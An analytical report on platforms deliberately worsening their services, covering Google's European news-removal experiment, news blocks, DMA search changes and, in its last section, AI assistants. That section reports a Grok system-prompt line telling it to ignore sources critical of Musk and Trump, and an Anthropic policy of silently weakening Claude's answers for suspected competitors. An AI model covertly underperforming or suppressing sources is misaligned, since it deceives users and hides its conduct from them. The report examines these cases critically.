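The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone link to a news story and show very short extracts, but gives publishers rights over longer previews. Google says it has licensing agreements with more than 4,400 publications in 24 countries. How much publishers should earn depends partly on how much their news is worth to Google. Google tried to measure that value directly, and complained that some published estimates were far too high.

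*Providing more data about news results in the EU* (Connal, 2024) announced Google's test in November 2024 as a response to requests from regulators and publishers. Earlier that year, Google had written in France that it would study the economic value of news to guide future negotiations, so the bargaining purpose was public. Google left France out of the test because of a dispute with the competition authority there, according to *Google says experiment shows news has 'no measurable impact' on ad revenue* (Tobitt, 2025).

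*EU 2025 Report on the value of news content* (Liu, 2025) describes a test that Google ran from 14 November 2024 to 31 January 2025. Google removed news publishers based in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway from the results of a random 1 percent of users in Belgium, Croatia, Denmark, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. Another random 1 percent saw the usual results. The removal covered 13,409 domains on Search, Google News and Discover, a feed of suggested articles. Clicks to those sites fell by 96 to 99 percent. For four months before the test, Google compared the two groups without changing their results, to check that they behaved alike.

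The results below cover the last four weeks. The last column shows the 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of values consistent with the data.

| Measure | Change when Google removed news | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users of web search | −0.77% | −0.97% to −0.58% |
| Daily users of Discover | −5.47% | −5.77% to −5.16% |
| Daily users of Google News | +1.54% | −0.55% to +3.62% |
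| Search advertising revenue | +0.02% | −0.48% to +0.52% |
| Discover advertising revenue | −2.03% | −3.16% to −0.91% |
| Revenue from all Google services, adjusted for profit margins | −0.03% | −0.49% to +0.43% |

Fewer people used Google each day, but its search revenue did not measurably change. Google says this is because the lost visits were mostly searches for news, which carry few advertisements. It told Maher (2025), in *Google news revenue research 'self serving', 'pure propaganda' say industry experts*, that news makes up less than 2 percent of searches worldwide and that it earns nothing on the vast majority of them. An American panel study by the data firm Datos put news and media at 2.4 percent of Google searches, close to Google's figure.

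The test showed no measurable change, but it could not rule out a loss of 0.48 percent, which would be €48 million for every €10 billion that Google earns from search advertising. That could pay for a lot of reporters, even though it is too small to distinguish from normal variation in Google's revenue.

#### Objections to the design

Most of the people Maher interviewed work for publishers, advise them or represent them in court. Some simply refused to believe Google, while others made arguments relevant to how much the test measured.

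Google's test removed most European publishers from the results but kept publishers outside Europe and posts about the news on YouTube and Facebook. After YouTube, the site that gained the most clicks was infobae.com, an Argentine news site, so Spanish users could evidently still find news in their own language. The test therefore does not measure what all news is worth to Google. Its design is defensible for a negotiation with European publishers alone, because Google could show the same substitutes if it really dropped them.

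Some users looked for news elsewhere on Google. An industry source suggested this to Maher, citing the rise in Google News users, and asked why Google had dismissed that rise as statistically insignificant. Google did so because the range for all eight countries combined includes zero. In Spain, however, daily Google News users rose by 11.7 percent, and the range excludes zero. Liu acknowledges that some people who could not find news on Search searched for "google news" instead, which means they noticed the missing news but stayed on Google.

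Google also did not tell users about the change, which is normal in a randomised trial. A real withdrawal would be public, and publishers would tell their readers about it. David Buttle, a former Financial Times executive, argued that some people would have gone elsewhere had they known. The 0.8 percent fall could therefore understate the fall after an announced withdrawal. The difference may not be large, though, since most people in Canada did not know about the block there after it had been in the news for a year.

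The ten-week test may also have been too short. Google planned to stop once search revenue, Discover revenue and the number of search users had levelled off, which they did. But Discover's audience was still shrinking, and Liu projects a final loss of about 7.3 percent. Users who reset their browser cookies during the test could also move out of the group without news, which would make the measured effect smaller. When Google counted only users whose cookies or accounts were older than the test, the fall in search users was 0.97 percent.

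Google also published less than it had promised. Connal had said the test would assess the effect on users' search experience and on traffic to publishers, but the published results focus on Google's revenue. An industry source told Maher that no data showed whether users found the substitutes as useful as news articles, and Liu gives no IS score for the altered results. Angela Mills Wade, a public affairs consultant in Brussels, objected that the test ignored the traffic and visibility publishers lost. Liu's report measures a carefully but puts no value on those losses, so it leaves out b.

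#### Are users captive?

Several critics thought the test proved Google's market power, which Google had not intended. Thomas Höppner, a competition lawyer whose firm is suing Google on behalf of British publishers, wrote that it "only confirms Google's entrenched monopoly". Users kept using Google even though their results were worse. Judge Mehta interpreted Google's 2020 quality experiments in a similar way.

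Höppner's argument combines two explanations that need different evidence. Users may stay because no other search engine is good enough, or because they do not notice that anything is missing. Nobody in the test could compare Google's page with a fuller one, so the data fit the second explanation at least as well as the first. A third possibility is that news searches earn Google almost nothing, in which case its search revenue would stay flat even if every news reader searched for news elsewhere and used Google for everything else. The revenue figure cannot distinguish these three explanations. A better test would tell a random half of the affected users what was missing and compare how many in each half searched elsewhere.

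Google called the publishers' criticisms "false statements" from people who disliked the outcome. It said that the experiment was robust, that counting searches instead of daily users would not have changed the revenue result, and that it was not calling European news unimportant. In August 2025 it reported, in a note added to *Our experiment on the value of European news content* (Liu, 2025), that an outside firm, Coalfire, had confirmed the setup, execution and calculations. That review answers doubts about the arithmetic but does not address what Google chose to measure.

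Platforms may publish only the experiments that help them. A platform that finds a = 40 has a strong reason not to publish the result. Google announced this test before it began, which made the result hard to withhold. It has never published comparable results from the tests it ran in Australia, Canada and California.

### Google's earlier tests and withdrawals

Google has removed news, or shown less of it, in several earlier disputes over payment.

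| Place | What Google did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2014 | Stopped showing extracts and images from publishers that refused to license them free | Axel Springer, a large publisher, gave in after about two weeks |
| Spain, 2014 | Closed Google News because a new law imposed a fee that publishers could not waive | Google reopened it in 2022, after Spain allowed publishers to negotiate individually |
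| Australia, 2021 | Hid some news sites from about 1% of users and threatened to withdraw its search engine | Google signed deals with publishers and stayed |
| Canada, 2023 | Hid news from under 4% of users for about five weeks, then said it would remove Canadian news links | Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year and kept the links |
| California, 2024 | Hid links to Californian news sites from a small share of users in the state | Lawmakers dropped the bill in return for a journalism fund |

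The German and Spanish cases provide the best evidence about b. Axel Springer said that visits from Google's search results to the affected titles had fallen by 40 percent and visits from Google News by 80 percent. Its chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, said that holding out would have cost the company too much. The economists Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jenő Pál found that after Google News closed in Spain, its former users read about 20 percent less news overall than similar people who had not used it. Small publishers lost visits, while large ones saw no significant change in total traffic.

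Small publishers therefore lose the most when a platform withdraws, while losing them barely affects the platform. Under the formula, they get nothing unless they bargain together with bigger publishers or the law sets the price.

### A refusal to pay, or pressure?

All of these companies can give an innocent explanation. If a law charges a platform for showing news, the platform may decide that news is not worth the charge and stop showing it, as a shop might stop selling a product when the supplier raises the price. Clegg made this argument for Facebook, writing that the company had to choose between paying open-ended subsidies and removing news.

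The argument works well for Meta in Canada. Facebook with news would cost about C$62 million a year more than Facebook without it, so removing news to avoid the bill falls outside the definition of strategic degradation, which requires the two versions to cost about the same. The length of the block supports this reading, since a company that was only bluffing would have had to settle or give up by now. Although the block is lawful, Meta also uses it as a bargaining chip, as Curran's remarks about the trade talks illustrate.

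The way a block ends is weak evidence of why a platform imposed it. Facebook restored news in Australia once the law had changed, as it would have done whether it had been applying pressure or only wanted to avoid an unacceptable bill.

Refusal to pay is a weaker explanation when the platform would not have had to pay for the content it removed. Nobody was going to charge Facebook for carrying the Bureau of Meteorology's page, and restoring it only required unblocking it. If managers delayed because the disruption helped them, the delay meets the definition of deliberate degradation. The whistleblowers say managers delayed for that reason, and Meta denies it.

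The timing of Google's tests in Australia, Canada and California raises a similar question. Google ran them while lawmakers were still debating, before it owed anything under the proposed laws, and described them as limited tests to learn how the legislation would affect its products. A small test is a sensible way for a company facing a new charge to find out what it would lose by dropping news. But the tests also gave politicians a preview of what would happen if they passed the law, and Google could have learned the same thing from a quiet test. News organisations, not Google, brought the Australian and Canadian tests to public attention, which counts against reading those two as threats.

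The European test fits the definition more closely than Google's description of it suggests. For 78 days, Google gave 1 percent of users in eight countries results that it knew were less useful for news, without telling them, partly to improve its position in negotiations. It still had to pay publishers under its existing agreements, so it saved no money. In its defence, regulators and publishers had asked for the data, the harm to each user was small, and Google runs thousands of experiments a year. Measuring the value of news probably requires removing it from some users' results. Whether such a test is acceptable probably depends less on the motive than on whether outsiders can check the design beforehand.

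In August 2023 the Washington Post reported that people who clicked on links to certain websites from X, formerly Twitter, waited about five seconds before the page began to load. The affected sites included the New York Times and Reuters, along with X's rivals such as Facebook, Instagram, Bluesky and Substack. Elon Musk, X's owner, had publicly attacked several of them. The delays to the news sites disappeared within hours of the Post's questions, and X did not explain them.

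A delay like this saves no licence fee, and removing it costs nothing, so the similar-cost condition is easy to meet. X also had to single out the affected sites, which makes an accident unlikely. The purpose is not established, because no law or negotiation over payment was involved and no document has emerged showing who ordered the delay or why. The delay might have served to keep users on X, punish its critics or hinder its competitors. Unlike a block, a five-second wait gives users little reason to suspect the platform, because most will blame the newspaper's website.

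### Australia removes the exit

The Australian Government concluded in *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament* that its 2021 Code had a "loophole" that let platforms avoid their obligations by withdrawing news. Meta had exposed this weakness in 2024, when it announced that it would not renew the deals it had signed with Australian publishers after its 2021 news block.

In August 2026, Australia's Parliament passed the News Bargaining Incentive, a levy that large platforms owe whether or not they carry news. It applies to companies with significant search or social media services and more than A$250 million a year in Australian digital advertising revenue, according to the Australian Taxation Office's *News bargaining incentive*. *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (Stan, 2026) reports a rate of 2.5 percent of that revenue.

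Platforms can reduce the levy by signing deals with at least eight news businesses. A deal with a large publisher counts for 150 percent of its value, and one with a small or medium-sized publisher for 200 percent. No single deal can offset more than a quarter of the levy. A platform with A$1 billion in Australian advertising revenue would owe A$25 million. It could offset the full amount with about A$16.7 million in deals with large publishers, or A$12.5 million with small or medium-sized ones.

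In the bargaining model, the levy makes failing to reach a deal expensive for the platform even when a is 0, because removing news does not reduce the A$25 million charge. The government gives any money it collects to the news industry, so publishers also lose less when talks fail. Both changes raise the payment publishers can expect. According to the Australian Government, assistant treasurer Daniel Mulino told reporters that platforms faced few consequences for walking away under the old rules and would now pay more.

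The levy removes the financial reward for blocking news but does not prevent it, and a company might still block news to discourage other countries from copying the law. Meta has also resisted in a second way, as it did in Canada. In June it argued that the levy would breach Australia's free trade agreement with the United States and could provoke an American response (Constantin, 2026, *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*).

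## Did regulation or Google make European search worse in 2026?

In September 2026 Google removed features from its European search results and blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. Meta had similarly blamed a law when it removed news in Canada. Google called the new results worse, so nobody disputes that it knew they were worse. Whether the change meets the definition of strategic degradation depends on whether Google could have shown Europeans a better page without breaking the rule.

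### Two years of warnings

Google had to comply from 7 March 2024. It gave comparison sites, including booking sites such as Expedia, their own units (boxes of results) for flights, hotels and shopping, and removed its own flight unit. Reuters' *Airlines, hotels warn Google changes may benefit large intermediaries* (2024) reported that hotels and airlines already feared the changes would send users to large online services at their expense. The Commission opened an investigation on 25 March.

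In November 2024 Google offered further changes. Android Central's *Google Search may become less useful for trip planning* describes a proposal for two equally formatted units, one for comparison sites and one for suppliers (the hotels, airlines and shops themselves), with new formats in which both could show prices and pictures. Google complained that some sites wanted to ban anything more sophisticated than a plain blue link, and tested such a page for hotel searches in a few countries. Skift's *Google Reverts to ’10 Blue Links’ for Travel Search Results* (2024) reports that the test removed a map with hotel rates that led to Google Travel, where Google earns money from advertising clicks. In December Oliver Bethell, a legal director at Google, reported in *Sharing data on our DMA hotels test* (2024) that people were less satisfied, took longer to find hotels, searched more and gave up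 more often.

The European Commission told Google in March 2025 that it was probably breaking the rule. Google replied in *The EU's competition rules are hurting consumers and businesses* that the findings increased "the risk of an even worse experience for Europeans". In its formal compliance report that month, however, Google maintained that its 2024 measures already satisfied the rule and confirmed that it had not changed them since, according to the Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026). Google therefore did argue during the case that compliance would harm quality, but it meant stricter compliance than it said the rule required.

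### What the Commission required

On 23 July 2026 the European Commission found that Google had favoured its own services in search since March 2024, fined it €460 million and gave it 60 days to comply. According to *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), which also covers a second fine over Google's app store, Google must treat other companies' services in search "in a fair and non-discriminatory manner by reference to its own services". The Commission required this outcome but did not prescribe a layout, and Google had to explain how it planned to comply.

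The reasoning behind the order left Google less freedom than that wording suggests. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the Commission's 153-page decision identified which parts of the page are separate Google services. The Commission found nine, including hotels, flights, trains, shopping, Google Maps, sports results and games such as solitaire. On searches that may lead to a purchase, a unit becomes a separate service once people can use it to filter and compare competing offers on the results page. A unit also counts as separate if Google fills it from a pre-selected pool of sources instead of searching the whole web.

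This rule gave Google a legal reason to remove some features. A row of hotels that people can filter by date and compare by live price looks like a hotel service run by Google. Without the dates and prices, the same row looks like ordinary search results, which Google may rank as it sees fit. But the rule allows Google to run a hotel service as long as it doesn't favour that service over rivals. Google could have kept the live prices and given rival services equal prominence and equally rich displays, roughly as it had proposed in 2024. Removing the features was the safer way to comply, and it is not known whether the Commission would have accepted the alternative.

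Google risked further penalties if it guessed wrong. *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026) gives the maximum penalty for continued non-compliance as 5 percent of average daily worldwide turnover. The fine equalled 0.13 percent of a year's turnover, which puts that maximum at nearly €50 million a day, so ten days of penalties could have cost more than the fine. The risk was not pressing, though, because on the day of the fine the Commission described the changes Google was already testing for shopping, hotels and flights as "substantial progress towards compliance".

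The most important gap in the public record is how those tests were designed. Early in 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Test Showing Vertical Search Services In EU* quoted a report, based on an unnamed source, that Google planned to try a page showing hotels, airlines and restaurants "with real-time data from feeds" above or below the comparison sites. By 23 July, Kent Walker was complaining that Google had to "strip away real-time Search features Europeans love", according to The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026). The live data had been dropped from the plan at some point in between. The Commission or rivals may have objected to it, or Google may have preferred to drop it, but neither side appears to have explained why.

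### The September page

Google launched the new page on 8 September. Foo Yun Chee's Reuters article, *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results*, describes one comparison site at the top, two more below it with fewer details, and then a row of hotels, airlines or restaurants without real-time prices. Google's algorithm sets the order. The table is based on Google's documentation for the two units and on Search Engine Journal's *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA* (2026).

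| | Comparison sites | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| When the unit appears | Searches for hotels, flights, long-distance trains or buses, and products | Only when the comparison sites' unit appears |
| Who can take part | Companies that Google has approved | Any direct provider serving users in the European Economic Area |
| Data | A feed or live connection is compulsory | Google crawls the website; a feed can improve the listing |
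| Prices | Shown where available | No real-time prices |

In the suppliers' unit, people can no longer filter by travel dates or use tags such as "budget" or "boutique", according to Skift. Google also removed its unit for vacation rentals and told property managers that it hoped to bring one back, PhocusWire reported. Rental listings remain on Google Maps and on Google's separate hotels site.

Some of the loss is narrower than Google describes. Nick Fox, a Google senior vice president, told an interviewer that "you can't find real-time pricing for a flight" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Nick Fox From Google Feels Sad & Terrible For European Searchers*). But according to Google's documentation, live connections fill the comparison sites' unit for flights, so travellers should still be able to find current fares there. The airline's own listing no longer shows a live fare.

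### Google's evidence

Google told Foo that this was the largest reduction in quality in the 29-year history of its search engine. As evidence, it said that it had tested the changes with millions of European users, who were highly dissatisfied because they had to retype queries to find what they wanted, and that its earlier DMA changes had cut free, direct booking traffic to European businesses by 30 percent. Stanciuc's objection that every figure is Google's own applies to both pieces of evidence. Google has not said publicly how it chose the users, how long the tests lasted or which page it used for comparison.

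The comparison page matters because the old one was hardly neutral. Ars Technica's *Google complies with EU rules for travel searches* (2026) reports that a hotel search outside Europe puts Google's own booking tools and sponsored links far above the ordinary results. People may like that page and may, as Google says, find hotels faster on it, but part of what Google calls quality also earns it money.

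TechFinitive's *Google moans that regulators are ruining search* repeats another objection from Ars Technica, that Google counts extra searches as a sign of dissatisfaction here but often cites them elsewhere as proof that people like a product. This inconsistency weakens the other claims more than this one, since the Bing bug also led people to type more queries by making the results worse. A weaker point in Google's evidence is that a short test can't separate lasting harm from the trouble people have adjusting to a new layout.

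The 30 percent figure describes the earlier changes and counts visits, not bookings. A guest who no longer clicks through to a hotel's website may still book the same room through an intermediary, in which case the hotel pays a commission but keeps the customer. Skift suggested watching the intermediaries' commissions in the next quarter to see whether business had moved to them. *Who benefits from Google's SERP?* (Calzada, Fageda and Quirós, 2026) studies the effect of the earlier changes on air travel, but it was presented in February, seven months before the redesign. There still seem to be no independent measurements of the September page. Search Engine Journal expected the first evidence to come from the traffic reports that Google gives website owners, filtered by country. Collecting search results automatically from outside Google has become harder, if reports that Google serves altered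 pages to rank trackers are right.

Even perfect data on the new page would not show whether the DMA or Google's design made search worse. Suppose 80 of every 100 hotel searches succeed on the page Google shows outside Europe and 70 succeed on the September page. If 76 would succeed on the best page the DMA allows, the law accounts for four of the ten lost searches and Google's design for six. If only 70 would succeed on that page, the law accounts for all ten. Google's account of its tests covers only how people reacted to its own new design, which gives no basis for estimating how well the best lawful page would perform.

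### An honest cost, or "malicious compliance"?

On the day of the launch, Engadget applied the phrase "malicious compliance" to Google, meaning that it was obeying an order in a way that makes the order look foolish. The phrase appeared above Washenko (2026), *Google will 'degrade' Search in Europe to avoid EU fines*, with a joke inviting Europeans to look up the definition on DuckDuckGo. Skift (2026) was blunter. It presented the stripped-down page as Google's answer to rivals who had spent years demanding a level playing field, and described the 2024 blue-links test as a threat of what would happen if Google didn't get its way.

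Google could use a worse search page in its campaign against the DMA. In September 2025 it argued in *The Digital Markets Act* that the law was forcing useful travel results off its site, and a visible decline helps that argument if users blame Brussels. The change came with a press statement, as one would expect if Google were degrading search to gain leverage. Fox listed the lost features again in late September while attacking a separate DMA decision, which would make Google share search queries with competitors. Google may also have had an advertising motive. In White's model, a search company gains when free listings become less useful, and Skift was soon asking how fast hotels should move money from the suppliers' unit into paid channels. However, Google gave up part of its own travel business, and no published figure shows whether it gained overall.

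The case that regulation made search worse, without deliberate degradation by Google, is also substantial. Google had predicted this kind of harm since 2024, when it could hardly have known what the decision would contain. The features it removed from the suppliers' unit are those the Commission treats in its reasoning as signs of a separate service. The Commission had also seen Google's tests and praised them, and by the same day Walker was already saying that live prices would be removed. If the tested pages lacked those prices, the Commission had in effect welcomed the design that Google now calls degraded.

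The businesses that Google says it was forced to hurt put the responsibility on Google's design. On the day of the decision, rail, airline and hospitality groups warned in the *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), published by CER, the European railway association, that "the solutions put forward by Alphabet", Google's parent, could structurally favour intermediaries over suppliers. They asked for a solution that preserved price transparency and did not ask the Commission to drop the rule. Their evidence is limited because they wrote before the launch and would want better placement under any system, but they clearly believed that Google could follow the rule without hiding their prices.

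Comparison sites had fewer complaints. Patrick Andrae, who runs the Berlin rental site HomeToGo, called the removal of Google's rental unit "a silver lining for fair competition". Thomas Höppner, the lawyer suing Google for British publishers, had said in July that the decision could open the way to the greatest improvement in online search in two decades. His forecast is about what rivals will build once they get traffic, so testing this autumn's search page can't confirm or refute it.

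By 9 September the Commission had not said whether the new design complied, and its 60-day deadline expired on 21 September. The July decision is therefore the best guide to the Commission's thinking, and on that evidence the law caused part of the loss. Equal treatment meant that Google had to stop giving its own units a privileged place, and some people found those units useful. It is much less certain that the law was responsible for the missing live prices, because Google had twice proposed designs that kept prices for suppliers. Critics have not shown that Google removed the prices to discredit the DMA.

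### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Google could answer much of this question by publishing its test data, including the page it used for comparison, how often people found what they wanted, and how both changed from week to week. The most useful results would be for the design reported early in the year, which had live data in the suppliers' listings. If Google tested that design and people found what they wanted much more often, Google knew of a better page and would have to explain why it chose the worse one. If they did no better, the missing prices matter less than Google claims.

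The answer also depends on which designs the Commission considers lawful. The Commission could publish what it told Google about live prices during their talks, or state in advance which of several designs it would accept. Google could then show each accepted design to a small random share of Europeans for a few months, with an outside body checking the method. Evidence that the Commission rejected live prices would support Google's account, while evidence that Google withdrew them without being asked would support its critics. The question also matters legally, because the DMA separately restricts gatekeepers from degrading their services.

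## How could an AI assistant's answers be made worse, and has it happened?

When Google removed live hotel prices from its European results, anyone could compare the new page with the old one. An AI assistant's answers are much harder to compare. It gives one answer instead of a list, so users cannot scroll down to a good result that the company ranked too low. If it doesn't show its sources, nobody can see which ones it left out. A single bad answer also proves little, because the model chooses its words partly at random and may draw on a user's earlier conversations, so answers can vary between runs and between users.

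The company can also change the assistant overnight without changing its name. Answers depend on the model, on settings such as how long it reasons before replying, and on the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company adds to every conversation. Users usually cannot read these instructions, and the company can rewrite them in minutes.

### Instructions to ignore sources

In February 2025 users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found a line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee who had come from OpenAI added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He said that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed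 it out and that Musk was not involved.

Somebody at xAI therefore deliberately degraded Grok's answers, when better ones would have cost nothing. It is less clear whose aims the change served. If Babuschkin's account is right, one employee misjudged what the company wanted, and managers undid the change when they learned of it. Nobody outside xAI has confirmed that account. A single person could change what Grok told everyone about two powerful men, whereas Facebook's over-broad news block in Australia involved product, policy and legal staff, who left a trail of documents.

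Users found the line because xAI let them read the system prompt. If the prompt had been hidden, they would have seen only answers that left out some critics.

xAI blamed another unauthorised change when Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in conversations that had nothing to do with it. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, the company responded by promising to publish the system prompt on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

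In July 2025 xAI changed the prompt again, telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Users accused Grok of a rightward tilt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). The July instruction affected far more answers than the February one, but it is harder to call dishonest. Under Grimmelmann's test it would be dishonest only if xAI's staff thought it made Grok's answers worse, and they may have sincerely distrusted the press.

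### A weaker model under the same name

Longer reasoning usually produces better answers but uses more computing power, so a provider can save money by making its model think less. In spring 2026, many users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, believed this had happened. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a senior director at the chip company AMD who wrote that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering". Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving money or diverting computing power to Mythos, its more powerful model. Anthropic denied both.

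Later in April, Anthropic published a post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes in its programming tool Claude Code and two related products.

| Date | Change | Stated purpose | Result | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | Shorter waits | Users found Claude less intelligent | 7 April |
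| 26 March | Old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour | Faster resumption | A bug kept clearing it on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful | 10 April |
| 16 April | Instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more | Less wordy output | Quality fell by 3 percent in one test | 20 April |

Anthropic wrote that "we never intentionally degrade our models". The evidence on the second change supports this. The bug made the servers reprocess text they would otherwise have kept in storage, which a company trying to save computing power would be unlikely to choose. Anthropic thinks this reprocessing used up customers' allowances faster than expected.

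The first change is harder to reconcile with the denial. Anthropic knew from its own tests that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits on most tasks, and it made medium effort the default anyway. It explained the change in the product and let users switch back, but most kept the new default, much as inattentive users in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues kept Bing. Users got faster answers and the better version needed more computing, so this was an ordinary trade-off that falls outside the definition of strategic degradation. A provider that wanted to cut costs quietly could make the same change without explaining it.

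Anthropic itself had trouble finding the causes. It began investigating in early March, but at first neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems. Each change reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, erratic decline. None of the changes affected the API, which developers use to send requests directly to the model. An outsider who ran statistical tests on the API for a swapped model would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code users were getting worse results.

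Anthropic attributed an earlier decline, in August and September 2025, to purely technical causes. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists requests sent to the wrong servers, corrupted output, and a fault that made the system pick lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted that it took too long to notice. The company is the only source for what went wrong in both years.

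### Weaker answers for suspected competitors

Two months after that denial, Anthropic announced that it would deliberately weaken some answers. The announcement was in the system card, a technical document released with its new model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage. When users asked for help building the most advanced language models, including their training systems and chips, Anthropic would limit Claude's effectiveness without telling them. It could alter the prompt, steer the model's internal activity or apply a small retrained component. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

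Anthropic handled risky requests about cybersecurity and biology differently, passing them to an older model, Opus 4.8, and telling the user. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, the launch announcement described those open restrictions but not the hidden one.

The policy drew fierce criticism. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Within two days, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the restriction visible.

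*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes the company's explanation. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim an invisible one more narrowly, with few false alarms, and release the model sooner. The company called this choice "the wrong tradeoff".

The restriction itself remains. Anthropic gives two reasons in the revised version of its *System Card* (2026). It worries about speeding up other developers who may lack adequate safeguards, and its terms of service already forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models.

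The original policy meets the definition of strategic degradation more clearly than any other case involving an assistant. Anthropic knew the answers would be worse because it had designed the safeguards to make them so. The full-strength model was already running, so a better answer would have cost about the same. The worse answer served Anthropic's aims at the user's expense, whether the main aim was safety or keeping competitors behind. Meeting the definition does not make the aim illegitimate. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that Anthropic had every right to keep others from building rival models with Fable, and that its mistake was doing so silently. The harm was also small, since the policy covered few requests and lasted only days.

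Hiding a safeguard matters most for the people it catches by mistake. Users who see a false alarm can report it, and such complaints have helped improve Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that flag risky requests. In a comment on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, one reader described using Fable to check the mathematics in a published paper after the change. Fable handed the task to Opus 4.8, and the reader thought the work was good and would not have noticed the switch without the message.

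Readers there also disagreed about whether the hidden version would have fooled a serious competitor. One thought a state-backed laboratory would work out the pattern within hours. Another replied that a laboratory that had never seen Fable's full effort on AI research would have nothing to compare it with, an argument that also applies to ordinary users.

Users can still get worse answers when an assistant openly switches them to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, on one set of tasks, the pass rate was 22.8 percent for those Fable handled itself and 17.6 percent for those its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, though the diverted tasks may also have been harder. But a user who is told about the switch can take the question to another company.

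### Advertising beside the answer

OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in $1 billion a year at their current rate, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. By then OpenAI sold advertising in 89 countries, and more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

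ChatGPT's advertising system uses the conversation to infer what the user wants, then runs an auction among advertisers (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). OpenAI planned advertisements for the free plan and the cheap Go plan, but not for the more expensive Plus and Pro plans. At launch, free users could turn advertisements off by accepting fewer daily messages. Microsoft also has advertising formats built for its Copilot assistant, Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertising across its apps, and Google chooses advertisements for AI Overviews partly from the text of the summary.

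A payment could degrade an answer if it changed which product the assistant recommended. OpenAI states that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and Microsoft has made a similar commitment. A system can use a conversation to pick an advertisement without changing the reply, so the design is compatible with that promise. However, outsiders cannot verify that the companies keep it, and paid influence on these assistants remains possible but unproven.

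Research on how people react to advertising in assistants is more advanced. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which people trusted an AI less when it labelled a product they had asked for as advertising, because it seemed less neutral. Tang and colleagues found that people can fail to recognise sponsored recommendations in a chatbot's reply even when the chatbot discloses them. In a survey of 1,000 American users, 27 percent said advertising would make them less willing to use personalised features.

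These studies measure users' reactions and do not test whether payment made a commercial assistant's advice worse. They do suggest that companies have an incentive to make paid recommendations hard to notice, because users trust a company less when they notice a label, while a recommendation they overlook does the company no harm until someone exposes it.

#### A model of plans, prices and advertising

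Ji and colleagues also offer a model of how an AI company might combine advertising with subscriptions. One provider serves people who differ in how much they value good answers, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (most). For each group the provider chooses the quality of the answers, the amount of advertising and the price. Quality, q, costs q²/2 in computing. Let L be the advertising load, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum). Then:

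- quality the user actually benefits from = q × (1 − d × L)
- advertising revenue per user = m × q × L + r × (L − L²/2)

The share of quality lost under a full load of advertising is d. Advertising lowers quality by steering recommendations, weakening trust, or making people withhold details the assistant needs. The r term is the part of the provider's advertising revenue that does not depend on answer quality. The m term reflects the higher value of advertisements when answers are better, because a model that interprets a request well can also match advertisements to it well.

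The table applies the model's formulas with d = 0.6, m = 0.2 and r = 0.15 to three users.

| How much the user values quality | Subscriptions only | With advertising |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | No useful service | Quality 0.12, full advertising, price 0.02 |
| 0.75 | Quality 0.50, price 0.31 | Quality 0.43, 71% of the maximum advertising, price 0.14 |
| 1 | Quality 1, price 0.75 | Quality 1, no advertising, price 0.79 |

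Advertising funds a basic service for the first user, whom the provider would otherwise not serve. The second user pays less but is worse off overall, because the answers are weaker and the advertisements reduce their benefit further, to 0.24. The third gets the same service as before but pays 5 percent more, because the middle plan is now a worse alternative and the provider can charge more without losing premium customers to it. This resembles the damaged goods strategy, except that the weaker version also uses less computing, so part of the cut in quality is ordinary cost saving.

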